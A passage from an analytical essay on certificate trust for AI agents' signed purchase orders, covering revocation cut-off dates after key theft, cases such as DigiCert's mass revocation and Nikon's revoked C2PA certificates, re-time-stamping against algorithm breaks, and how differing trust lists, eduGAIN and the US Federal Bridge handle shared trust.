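- Logged time against revocation: accept a record logged before June 1, as Sello does.
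- Logged time against theft: accept a record logged before March 1, the estimated date of the theft.

| Record | Date written in it | Logged | Total removal | Signer's date | Logged before revocation | Logged before theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest order | February 10 | February 10 | Rejects (wrong) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Honest order | April 10 | April 10 | Rejects (wrong) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects (wrong) |
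| Forged order | April 20 | April 20 | Rejects | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects |
| Forged order | February 20 | July 5 | Rejects | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects | Rejects |
| Honest order, logged late | February 25 | July 8 | Rejects (wrong) | Accepts | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) |

Removing the root entirely stops both forgeries but also rejects all three honest orders. Relying on the signer's date keeps the honest orders but lets in both forgeries, including one that the thief backdated as WoSign did. This rule gets worse with time, because the thief can keep producing "February" orders for years.

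Both rules based on logged time reject the honest order that reached the log late. The provider can prevent this error by refusing to act on any order that arrives without proof of logging. The rules then differ only over April's orders, since Sello's rule accepts the forged one and the theft rule rejects the honest one.

Let $T$ be the date of the theft, $R$ the date of revocation, and $c$ a cut-off date between them. The provider will accept forged records logged from $T$ to $c$ and reject honest ones logged from $c$ to $R$. With an earlier cut-off, it accepts fewer forged records but rejects more honest ones, so no date avoids both errors.

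Honest orders may far outnumber forged ones. If the customer's agent placed two honest orders a day over the 92 days from March 1 to June 1, and the thief placed three in all, a single rule for the whole period would force the provider to either accept three forgeries or void 184 honest orders. It would do better to treat everything logged in those three months as disputed and compare each order with the customer's approval records. At ten minutes each, checking all 187 orders would take about 31 hours. The software could still decide automatically about anything logged before March or after May.

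### Who chooses the date

Investigators may also get the date of the theft wrong. If the thief took the key on February 1, every forgery logged in February would be accepted under a March 1 cut-off. Szalachowski and colleagues solve this for CAs by treating a certificate as invalid until it is logged, so the cut-off depends only on the date of the first false entry. A CA can find that entry by comparing the log with its own records. With orders, the customer would have to recognise which of its own agent's purchases were false, and a thief could make the early ones look ordinary.

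The customer may also have a reason to lie about when its key was stolen. Suppose it regrets a three-year renewal that its agent genuinely signed on April 10. If the provider accepts any theft date the customer names, the customer can escape the contract by claiming that someone stole the key on April 1. A revocation date is safer because the log records when the customer published it. Under *tsa-policy.md*, a time-stamping policy, a time-stamp shows that a signature was made in time if the time-stamp comes before both the certificate's expiry and its revocation.

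A contract could therefore make the customer liable for orders logged before the customer reported the theft, unless evidence from someone else supports an earlier date. The customer would lose money by reporting late, and the provider could act on an order without worrying that the customer might later backdate the theft to avoid liability. This is harsh on a customer that couldn't have known about the theft, so the contract might cap its liability or exclude orders that were obviously unusual for that customer.

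### DigiCert's 24 hours

Issuers also come under pressure to revoke late. In July 2024 DigiCert discovered that it had left out a required underscore for some customers in one version of a domain check. The underscore goes in front of the random value that an applicant publishes in DNS. Some services let users create their own subdomains but don't allow underscores in the names, so requiring one keeps a user from passing the check for the whole domain.

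The mistake affected about 83,000 certificates and 6,800 customers. Almost all of those certificates had probably gone to the right owners, but industry rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them. Alegeus, a US company that runs health benefit accounts, obtained a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Utah that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert gave some other customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, until August 3.

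Alegeus had a sympathetic case, because DigiCert's omission of a single character might have left people unable to use their accounts. But a court that grants one customer an order delaying revocation leaves everyone else relying on certificates that the rules treat as unsafe. People whom a thief might rob using such a certificate wouldn't be in court to object, because they wouldn't yet know they were affected.

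Delaying revocation does more lasting harm to evidence, because under Sello's rule each extra day lets the thief forge records that will still pass years later. An issuer could limit this harm by logging a notice of suspicion as soon as it learns of a problem, even if a court or a frightened customer delays the revocation. Providers could then keep accepting small orders but treat everything logged after the notice as disputed.

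Date-based withdrawal should also reduce the pressure, because customers who know that their old records will survive have less reason to fight it. They would still want time to move their agents to new keys, but that takes only days or weeks, so a short suspension with a fixed end might be enough.

### Nikon's cameras and the photographs nobody could save

All these rules assume that the key was safe for some period. Nikon had no such period to rely on. On August 27, 2025, it released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack had found a way around it.

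The flaw was in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) describes how a photographer can choose a raw file on the memory card as one exposure and have the camera blend it with a new one. The camera signed the result even if the raw file came from somewhere else. Horshack began with a picture from a second Z6 III that had no certificate. He then wrote a program to convert any image into Nikon's raw format, and got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

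Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension only stopped new users from getting certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate.

Later that month Nikon emailed everyone who had registered to say it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the feature. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email, in which Nikon wrote that credentials on photographs already taken were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance."

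Nikon had little choice. The flaw had been in the software from the first day, so a time-stamp of August 28 was no better evidence than one of September 10. A photographer who had never used the multiple-exposure mode lost the same proof as Horshack, who told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

The revocation also failed to stop the forgeries. C2PA makes the check for revoked certificates optional, because asking a CA about a certificate can reveal which file someone is looking at. PetaPixel reports that the available checking tools skipped it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forged images failed. More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues tested one of these images. Adobe's tool still marked the signature valid and another tool marked it invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (They date the revocation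 to November 2025, though Horshack's test shows that it had taken effect by late September.) So honest photographers had lost Nikon's backing, while a fake could still pass.

Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require revocation checks. They argue that software could protect privacy by downloading a complete list of revoked certificates, which C2PA currently forbids. C2PA objects that such lists can be large and slow to download. That is a reasonable concern for a phone displaying a photo, but a provider's gateway could easily download a list every hour.

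With more detail in the signed record, some of the photographs might have stayed trusted. If the camera had reliably recorded the shooting mode, C2PA's tools could have rejected only multiple exposures. Similarly, suppose one version of the software in an agent's recorder omits the contract length from orders that pass through a particular tool. If each record includes the software version and the tool, the list keeper can withdraw trust from the affected records alone. If not, every record from that version is suspect, and the provider has to rely on its own books and the customer's approvals.

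### When the signature algorithm fails

If someone found a fast way to calculate private keys from public ones, the damage would be worse than from a stolen key, because they could forge any signer's signature. A genuine signature from 2026 would look no different from a forgery made in 2031, and revoking one key or removing one root wouldn't help.

An old record can survive this if someone proves, before the algorithm fails, that its signature already existed. The holder of the record would proceed as follows:

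1. Collect the record, its signature, the certificates, the status replies and any earlier time-stamp.
2. Hash all of them together with a hash function that is still sound.
3. Get a new time-stamp on the hash from a service that signs with a stronger algorithm.
4. Repeat the process before the new algorithm weakens.

In 2031 the provider would check the newest time-stamp first. If it shows that the whole package existed in 2026, when nobody could forge the old signature, that signature still counts. The chain breaks if anyone waits too long at any step. Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification allows a later entry in a file to carry a time-stamp for an earlier one, but the checking software uses that time-stamp only if the earlier signature has no valid one of its own.

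In a public log, one new time-stamp on the tree head can protect a billion records, because the tree head depends on every record beneath it. This works as long as the hash function remains secure. If it began to weaken, the log operator would have to hash every record again with a new function while the operator could still use the old one to show that the records were the originals.

C2PA's rules for checking software need a cutoff date for each signature algorithm, like the one C2PA already allows for each root. Under version 2.3, software must reject a file whose signature algorithm is on neither the allowed list nor the deprecated list, whatever its time-stamp. Taking a broken algorithm off both lists would therefore invalidate every old file that used it, while leaving it on the deprecated list could let new forgeries pass.

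Findings from late 2026 make this more urgent. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification permits only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in certificates, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. The main replacements rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of those problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break ML-DSA, the US standard for lattice signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises people to keep moving to the new standards.

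A separate development matters more for existing records. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Website owners can change their keys after someone announces a break, but people who hold old evidence need to time-stamp it beforehand, because a later time-stamp can't show which signatures were genuine. When the discoveries are unpublished, those people may not know how much time they have.

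A provider with contracts that run for several years should therefore start re-time-stamping its records now. It could get two time-stamps for each tree head, one signed with ML-DSA and one with a method that relies only on hash functions, so that a new attack on lattice-based signatures wouldn't break both. Log operators could do this every month for all their customers at very little cost. Providers with many small orders that nobody will dispute after a year could leave those out and start with their largest contracts.

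## What happens when operators' trust lists differ

A provider that withdraws a root carefully can keep its own old evidence, but other companies may use a different cut-off date or may never have accepted the root. Suppose the provider in the cloud renewal accepted the customer's own root and kept the signed three-year order. It later applies for a loan and offers its contracts as collateral. If the bank's software doesn't have the customer's root, the order fails the bank's check, and the provider has to prove the sale some other way.

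People who favour local choice would say that only the provider's own list mattered, because the provider took the risk when it accepted the order. Critics would reply that evidence is useful mainly for convincing others. Little data exists on agents' trust lists yet, but researchers have compared the web's in detail.

### How many separate lists the web has

Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Your Roots*, worked out which trust lists everyday software depends on. They took the 200 most common programs and versions in ten minutes of traffic at a large content delivery network, and identified the default list for 154 of them. They then collected 619 dated copies of ten lists, the oldest from 2000, and measured how far apart the lists were. For lists $A$ and $B$, the distance is

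$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no root in common.

The ten lists fell into four groups, around Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Java. Mozilla's group served 34% of the 200 programs, Apple's 23% and Microsoft's 20%, and none used Java's. Android, Node.js and the Linux distributions had their own lists, copied from Mozilla's. Most of the web therefore depended on the judgement of three organisations. Google has since given Chrome its own list.

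Those three organisations disagreed about many roots. *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) counted 432 on Microsoft's list, 159 on Apple's and 158 on Mozilla's, with only 123 on all three. Microsoft and Mozilla shared 145, which puts their lists 0.67 apart on the scale above. But of the about 585,000 trusted certificates in use that the study examined, only 27 depended on a root that just one of the three accepted. A few large CAs issue most certificates, and those CAs are on every list.

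This is reassuring for the web but probably not for agents. If a thousand companies each certify their own agents, there is no large issuer that everyone already accepts, and differences between lists would affect far more than 27 records in 585,000.

### Copies that fall behind

Copying a list saves work, but someone has to keep the copy current. Ma and colleagues measured how many significant updates each copy was behind Mozilla's list on average, and how long it kept roots that Mozilla had removed for urgent security reasons. Those roots included ones from CNNIC, a Chinese CA whose customer had issued false certificates, and Certinomis, a French CA with a series of violations.

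| Copied list | Average updates behind Mozilla | Days it kept CNNIC after Mozilla's removal | Days it kept Certinomis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine Linux | 0.73 | No data | 262 |
| Debian and Ubuntu | 1.96 | 256 | 332 |
| Node.js | 2.1 | 271 | 109 |
| Android | 3.22 | 131 | 430 |
| Amazon Linux | 4.83 | 571 | 630 |

Independent operators could also be slow to remove an authority. Microsoft, for example, kept CNNIC on its list for 944 days after Mozilla dropped it. The dates are approximate because they come from published versions of each list.

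Some copies also couldn't reproduce Mozilla's cut-off dates, because they could only include a root or leave it out. When Mozilla set a cut-off date for twelve Symantec roots in 2020, Debian deleted eleven of them, but got so many complaints that it put them back. As a result, Debian trusted Symantec more than Mozilla did. Node.js skipped Mozilla's update, so it also kept two unrelated roots that the update removed, one of them for breaking Mozilla's rules.

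FreeBSD, another operating system, had the same problem this year. Oldach (2026), in *secure/caroot*, reported in July that FreeBSD still trusted Chunghwa Telecom's ePKI root, although Mozilla no longer accepted website certificates issued under that root after April 15, 2025. FreeBSD sorts roots into a trusted folder and an untrusted one, and neither matches Mozilla's decision to reject only certificates issued after the cut-off. By July the older website certificates had expired, so moving the root to the untrusted folder would have done no harm. If the root had been used for signed orders, the same move would have voided every honest record from before the cut-off.

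Two companies may disagree about a chain even when both accept its root. In *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a year of traffic on a university campus, including 731,175 chains from issuers outside the public lists. The chains often contained unnecessary certificates, which led to inconsistent results when software checked them. Companies that run their own CAs for agents would be issuers of this kind.

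### Who gains when someone adds a root

Anyone who controls a computer can add a root to it. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains how Chrome treats these additions. On Windows and macOS, Chrome ignores the roots that came with the operating system but uses any that a person or an administrator has added. It also respects local removals. (For connections that use QUIC, a newer transport protocol, it applies only the removals.)

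Chrome requires public logging and limits lifetimes for certificates issued under the roots on its own list, but not for those issued under local roots. A company can therefore run internal websites without publishing their names. But a false certificate issued under a local root may never appear in any log.

Local root certificates are common. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Rusted Anchors*, collected 1.17 million of them from volunteers' computers in five months and linked them to 5,005 organisations. Antivirus software, parental-control programs, governments and malware had added some of them. Many of the certificates collected had weak keys.

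The best-known case is Superfish, an advertising program that Lenovo installed on some of its laptops. It added a root certificate so that it could insert adverts into encrypted pages. In 2015 researchers found that all of these laptops had the same private key, and extracted it. Anyone with the key could then impersonate a website to the laptops' owners. The advertiser and Lenovo stood to make money from the root, while the buyers bore the risk, mostly without knowing the root was there.

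In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government root certificate, which let the state read encrypted traffic without setting off browser warnings. According to Lantern's summary of a study by Raman and colleagues, Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificate on August 21, even on computers whose owners had installed it. The browser makers overruled the owners' choice to trust the certificate, but it's hard to say they were wrong, since few owners had chosen freely.

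Russia's case is less clear-cut. Its government set up a national CA in 2022, after sanctions led some foreign CAs to stop serving Russian organisations. A bank that could no longer renew its certificate abroad had a good reason to use a domestic root. But a state that controls both the root and the network can impersonate any site to software that accepts the root.

Major browsers didn't add the Russian root to their lists, so app makers put it directly into their apps. *Beyond OS Trust Stores* (Tolley, Morse and Crandall, 2026) found the national CA's certificates in 399 (28.6%) of 1,394 Android apps from RuStore, a Russian app store. Among the 100 most popular apps, those with the certificates accounted for 81.4% of downloads. The researchers looked at the apps' files without running them, so some of the certificates may never be used. They also didn't compare the apps with their Google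 Play versions.

The study's most useful finding for agents is that 81 apps stored the root certificate under the same file name in the same folder. This suggests that the developers got it with a shared component and didn't each decide to add it. An operator that builds its agents from someone else's toolkit could acquire roots in the same way, and the toolkit maker would then have chosen part of the operator's trust list.

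### Counting agreements and rejections

If every pair of companies has to exchange keys, $n$ companies need

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

agreements. That is 28 for eight companies, the number in the ATI simulation, and 499,500 for a thousand. SPIFFE's relationships run in one direction, so a thousand companies using it would need 999,000 of them. Few companies deal with everyone, though. If each of the thousand had 20 partners, they would need only 10,000 agreements between them.

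A record that passes through several companies creates a different problem. Say the customer's agent sends the renewal to a reseller's agent, which passes it to the cloud provider, so that three lists are involved. Assume that each company has a 2% chance of having accepted a particular bad root and a 10% chance of lacking a particular good one, and that the three choose independently. The outcome depends on how they combine their lists:

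| Rule for accepting the record | Bad root accepted | Good root rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The root is on the provider's list | 2% | 10% |
| It is on any of the three lists | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| It is on at least two | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| It is on all three | 0.0008% | 27.1% |

The second row comes from $1-0.98^3$ and $0.1^3$, and the last from $0.02^3$ and $1-0.9^3$.

Companies can end up with one of these rules without choosing it. If each company checks the record before passing it on, the order goes through only when all three accept the root, and more than a quarter of good roots fail that test. If the provider accepts a record because someone along the way has checked it, one careless company can let a forgery through. Requiring two of the three to accept the root looks like the best compromise here, but the companies would have to share their results.

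If all three companies had copied the same list, every row would return to 2% and 10%.

### What could go wrong for agents

An operator's trust list will include its own root, so its software will report the operator's records as valid even if nobody else has accepted that root. An auditor who uses that software learns only that the operator accepts its own records. Anyone who reports that a record is valid should therefore say which list they checked it against.

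A large marketplace could require every agent to have a certificate from an issuer on the marketplace's list. A small supplier could still choose other roots, but it would lose sales there. This outcome is likely, because Ma and colleagues found that most makers of operating systems preferred copying Mozilla's list to running their own. Copying Chrome's list wouldn't suit agents either, since Google advises that it may not be right for tasks such as checking clients' certificates or signed code.

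**Issuers could choose the laxest lists.** Ma and colleagues found 30 roots that only Microsoft accepted for websites. CAs had applied to Mozilla to include eleven of them, but Mozilla refused seven and the CAs abandoned the other four applications. A lax list does limited harm on the web because a CA needs every major browser's approval. An issuer for agents needs to be on only the lists of the companies its customers deal with, so it could look for the ones that are easiest to join.

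A trust list with more roots isn't always careless. Purushothaman and colleagues counted 61 government roots at Microsoft, 11 at Apple and 9 at Mozilla. But Microsoft's contracts are supposed to limit each government to its own country's names, though the researchers couldn't tell whether Microsoft's software enforced those limits.

A common standard would give issuers less reason to shop around. According to *S/MIME by Root Program* (Davidson, 2026), the industry group for email certificates discussed in March whether its rules should match those of the strictest root program. Matching them would raise the minimum for everyone, but whoever runs the strictest program would then be writing the rules for all the others.

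When some companies are slow to remove a compromised root, a thief with a stolen issuer key can look for whichever one updates last. If 95% of a thousand gateways remove the root within a week, 50 still accept forgeries. After eMudhra, even Apple needed three weeks to fix some of its own tools.

In a lawsuit over the renewal, the provider's expert could check the order against the provider's list and find it valid, while the customer's expert could check it against another list and find it invalid. Each finding would be correct for the list used, so the court would have to decide which list, version and date applied. An insurer would have to decide the same before paying a claim for a forged order.

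The parties can settle much of this in advance by naming the trust list in their contract. For each large order, the provider should also save a copy of the list it used, since the list may change before anyone disputes the record.

The IETF is drafting a way for software to announce, when it connects, which roots it accepts, so that the other side can send a suitable certificate. This would help the agent place its order, but an insurer reading the record three years later can't ask the agent for a different certificate. The customer could get certificates for the agent's key from two or three issuers at the start and attach them all.

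### When everyone accepts the same bad root

However, a shared list can fail everywhere at once. All the major browser makers had accepted eMudhra before anyone found its weak keys. A company that kept its own short list, without eMudhra's root or the Sectigo root that certified the same keys, would have been safe from the start.

Procert, a Venezuelan CA, is a test case for this argument. Mozilla admitted it in 2010 and removed it in 2017 after repeated violations. Microsoft and Java never accepted it for websites, and Android left it out when copying Mozilla's list, so Mozilla's mistake didn't affect their users. Debian, Node.js and Amazon Linux copied Procert from Mozilla's list and kept it for 146, 161 and 461 days after Mozilla removed it.

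Apple never listed Procert, but it did list a Venezuelan government root with Procert as a subordinate authority. Apple has since blocked that root. A company that wants the protection of a separate list therefore has to know which authorities each root can certify, as well as which roots it has accepted.

The damage from Procert was limited because some operators made their own trust decisions, but it lasted longer because others kept separate copies of a trust list. An operator that wants the protection of independent judgement has to review roots itself or pay someone to do it, and most list makers in Ma and colleagues' study had avoided that work.

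### A common core with published changes

One compromise is for operators to start from a shared list and publish their changes. If $C$ is the common core, $A$ the roots an operator adds and $R$ the roots it removes, its list is

$$L=(C\cup A)\setminus R$$

A provider could add its regular customers' roots and remove any core issuer it distrusted. If it logged each change publicly, as SCITT services must, a bank or court could look up the list as it stood on the day of the order. The provider's additions would reveal its customers, so it might log only a hash of the list and show the contents to whoever needs them.

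Linux distributions already work roughly like this. The format must be able to express a cut-off date, or operators will face the choice Debian faced between keeping a root and deleting it. It should also separate roots by purpose. Debian and Ubuntu once accepted 19 roots for use with websites, although Mozilla had approved those roots only for other uses. *Investigating hidden root certificates in the wild* (Zhang, 2022) suggests keeping the system's roots apart from the user's and giving them different levels of trust. For a provider, that would mean limiting each added root to one customer.

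### eduGAIN

Universities have run a federation on this scale for years. eduGAIN lets researchers log in to a foreign university's service with their home university account. The home university vouches for the login, and the service decides whether to accept it. Each country usually has its own federation, which registers its members. According to Internet2, the US research network, eduGAIN collects the federations' membership data into one signed file, and each federation decides how much of it to use.

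GÉANT's *eduGAIN Assembly service owner update* (2025), from the European network organisation that runs eduGAIN, lists 83 federations with 6,184 organisations' login systems and 3,898 services. The shared file succeeds in avoiding the roughly 24 million separate arrangements it would take to connect every login system to every service.

However, each service has to make its own checks. GÉANT's *Proposals for additional scope checking in eduGAIN* (2026) warns that if a service doesn't compare a login with the names registered to the university that sent it, a rogue university could vouch for people at another university. Name limits in agents' certificates address the same danger.

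It can also be hard to reach anyone when something goes wrong. GÉANT's *eduGAIN Futures WG recommendations* reported that only 33 of 74 member federations had published a security contact, although 30 of those 33 answered a test message. By December 2025, 65 of 83 had one. Coverage is much lower among the federations' own members. GÉANT's *eduGAIN Quality Analysis Report* (2025) puts it at 44% overall and 35% for login systems, which vouch for people. If an agent federation had the same gap, a provider that received a forged order would often have nobody to warn.

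Local independence also causes problems for the central service, eduGAIN. *eduGAIN* (Axelsson and Vaghetti, 2026), a conference presentation, lists slow change, diverse policies and low predictability among the service's problems. National federations can tighten their own rules, as South Africa's SAFIRE (2025) did in September 2025 by publishing a dated set of requirements, but each has to do so separately.

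eduGAIN still has power over which federations take part. In January 2023 it removed two Russian federations, RUNNET AAI and FEDURUS, at its executive committee's request, according to eduGAIN's *Membership news from last 18 months*. The decision applied to whole federations, regardless of what any individual university in them had done. eduGAIN is also testing a newer design that would make its role more explicit by placing it above the national federations as a "superior trust anchor" (GÉANT, 2026).

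### The US Federal Bridge

The US government instead used a central "bridge" to connect agencies that already had their own CAs. The bridge and each agency's CA sign certificates for each other. Software at the Treasury can then follow a chain from the Treasury's root, through the bridge, to a certificate from NASA's CA, without anyone adding NASA's root to a trust list. A thousand members need a thousand agreements with the bridge, compared with 499,500 to connect every pair directly.

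Federal PKI's *Entities that are Cross-Certified with the Federal Bridge Certification Authority (FBCA)* lists the bridge's members, including NASA and the Treasury, which both joined on September 18, 2002. Each member has an assurance level, such as medium or high, but the organisation relying on a certificate makes the final decision. A cloud provider could use these levels to accept small orders from any member and large ones only from members with a high rating.

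Cross-signatures can carry trust further than anyone intended. In *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing*, Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld (2020) found that software using Mozilla's list accepted certificates from the federal system, although Mozilla had never listed its root, because a CA that Mozilla did accept had vouched for it somewhere in the chain. They also found cases in which someone revoked a CA's certificate but missed another that led to the same key. Certinomis, on its own authority, vouched for StartCom after browser makers had rejected StartCom, and took 111 days to disclose it.

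Cross-signing also has benefits. Let's Encrypt used it to issue certificates that worked in existing browsers long before its own root was widely accepted. An agent bridge could keep that advantage and reduce the danger by allowing each member to issue certificates only for its own agents' names and forbidding members to introduce anyone else. It could also require members to log every certificate they sign for another CA, so that a company removing a bad root could find all the routes to it.

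### Measurements that would settle it

An outside group could test local choice by having 50 providers, banks and insurers check the same thousand genuine orders against their own lists, with the companies' permission. If nearly all the orders passed nearly everywhere, as certificates do on the web, critics of local choice would have little reason for concern. If a tenth of them failed at the average bank, companies that expect to show their records to others would need a common core list.

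The group could also ask the 50 companies to accept a harmless test root. It could then announce the root's removal without warning and time how long each company took to drop it. Local lists would look much safer if almost all the companies dropped it within a day than if some took more than a year, as Amazon Linux did with CNNIC.

The benefit of diversity is harder to measure before an issuer fails. When one does, investigators should count how many operators had its root on their trust lists, how many had reviewed it themselves and how many had copied it. If the operators that did their own reviews were exposed much less often, the extra rejections might be justified. If most of them had accepted the same issuer anyway, their separate reviews would have caused extra rejections without much protection.
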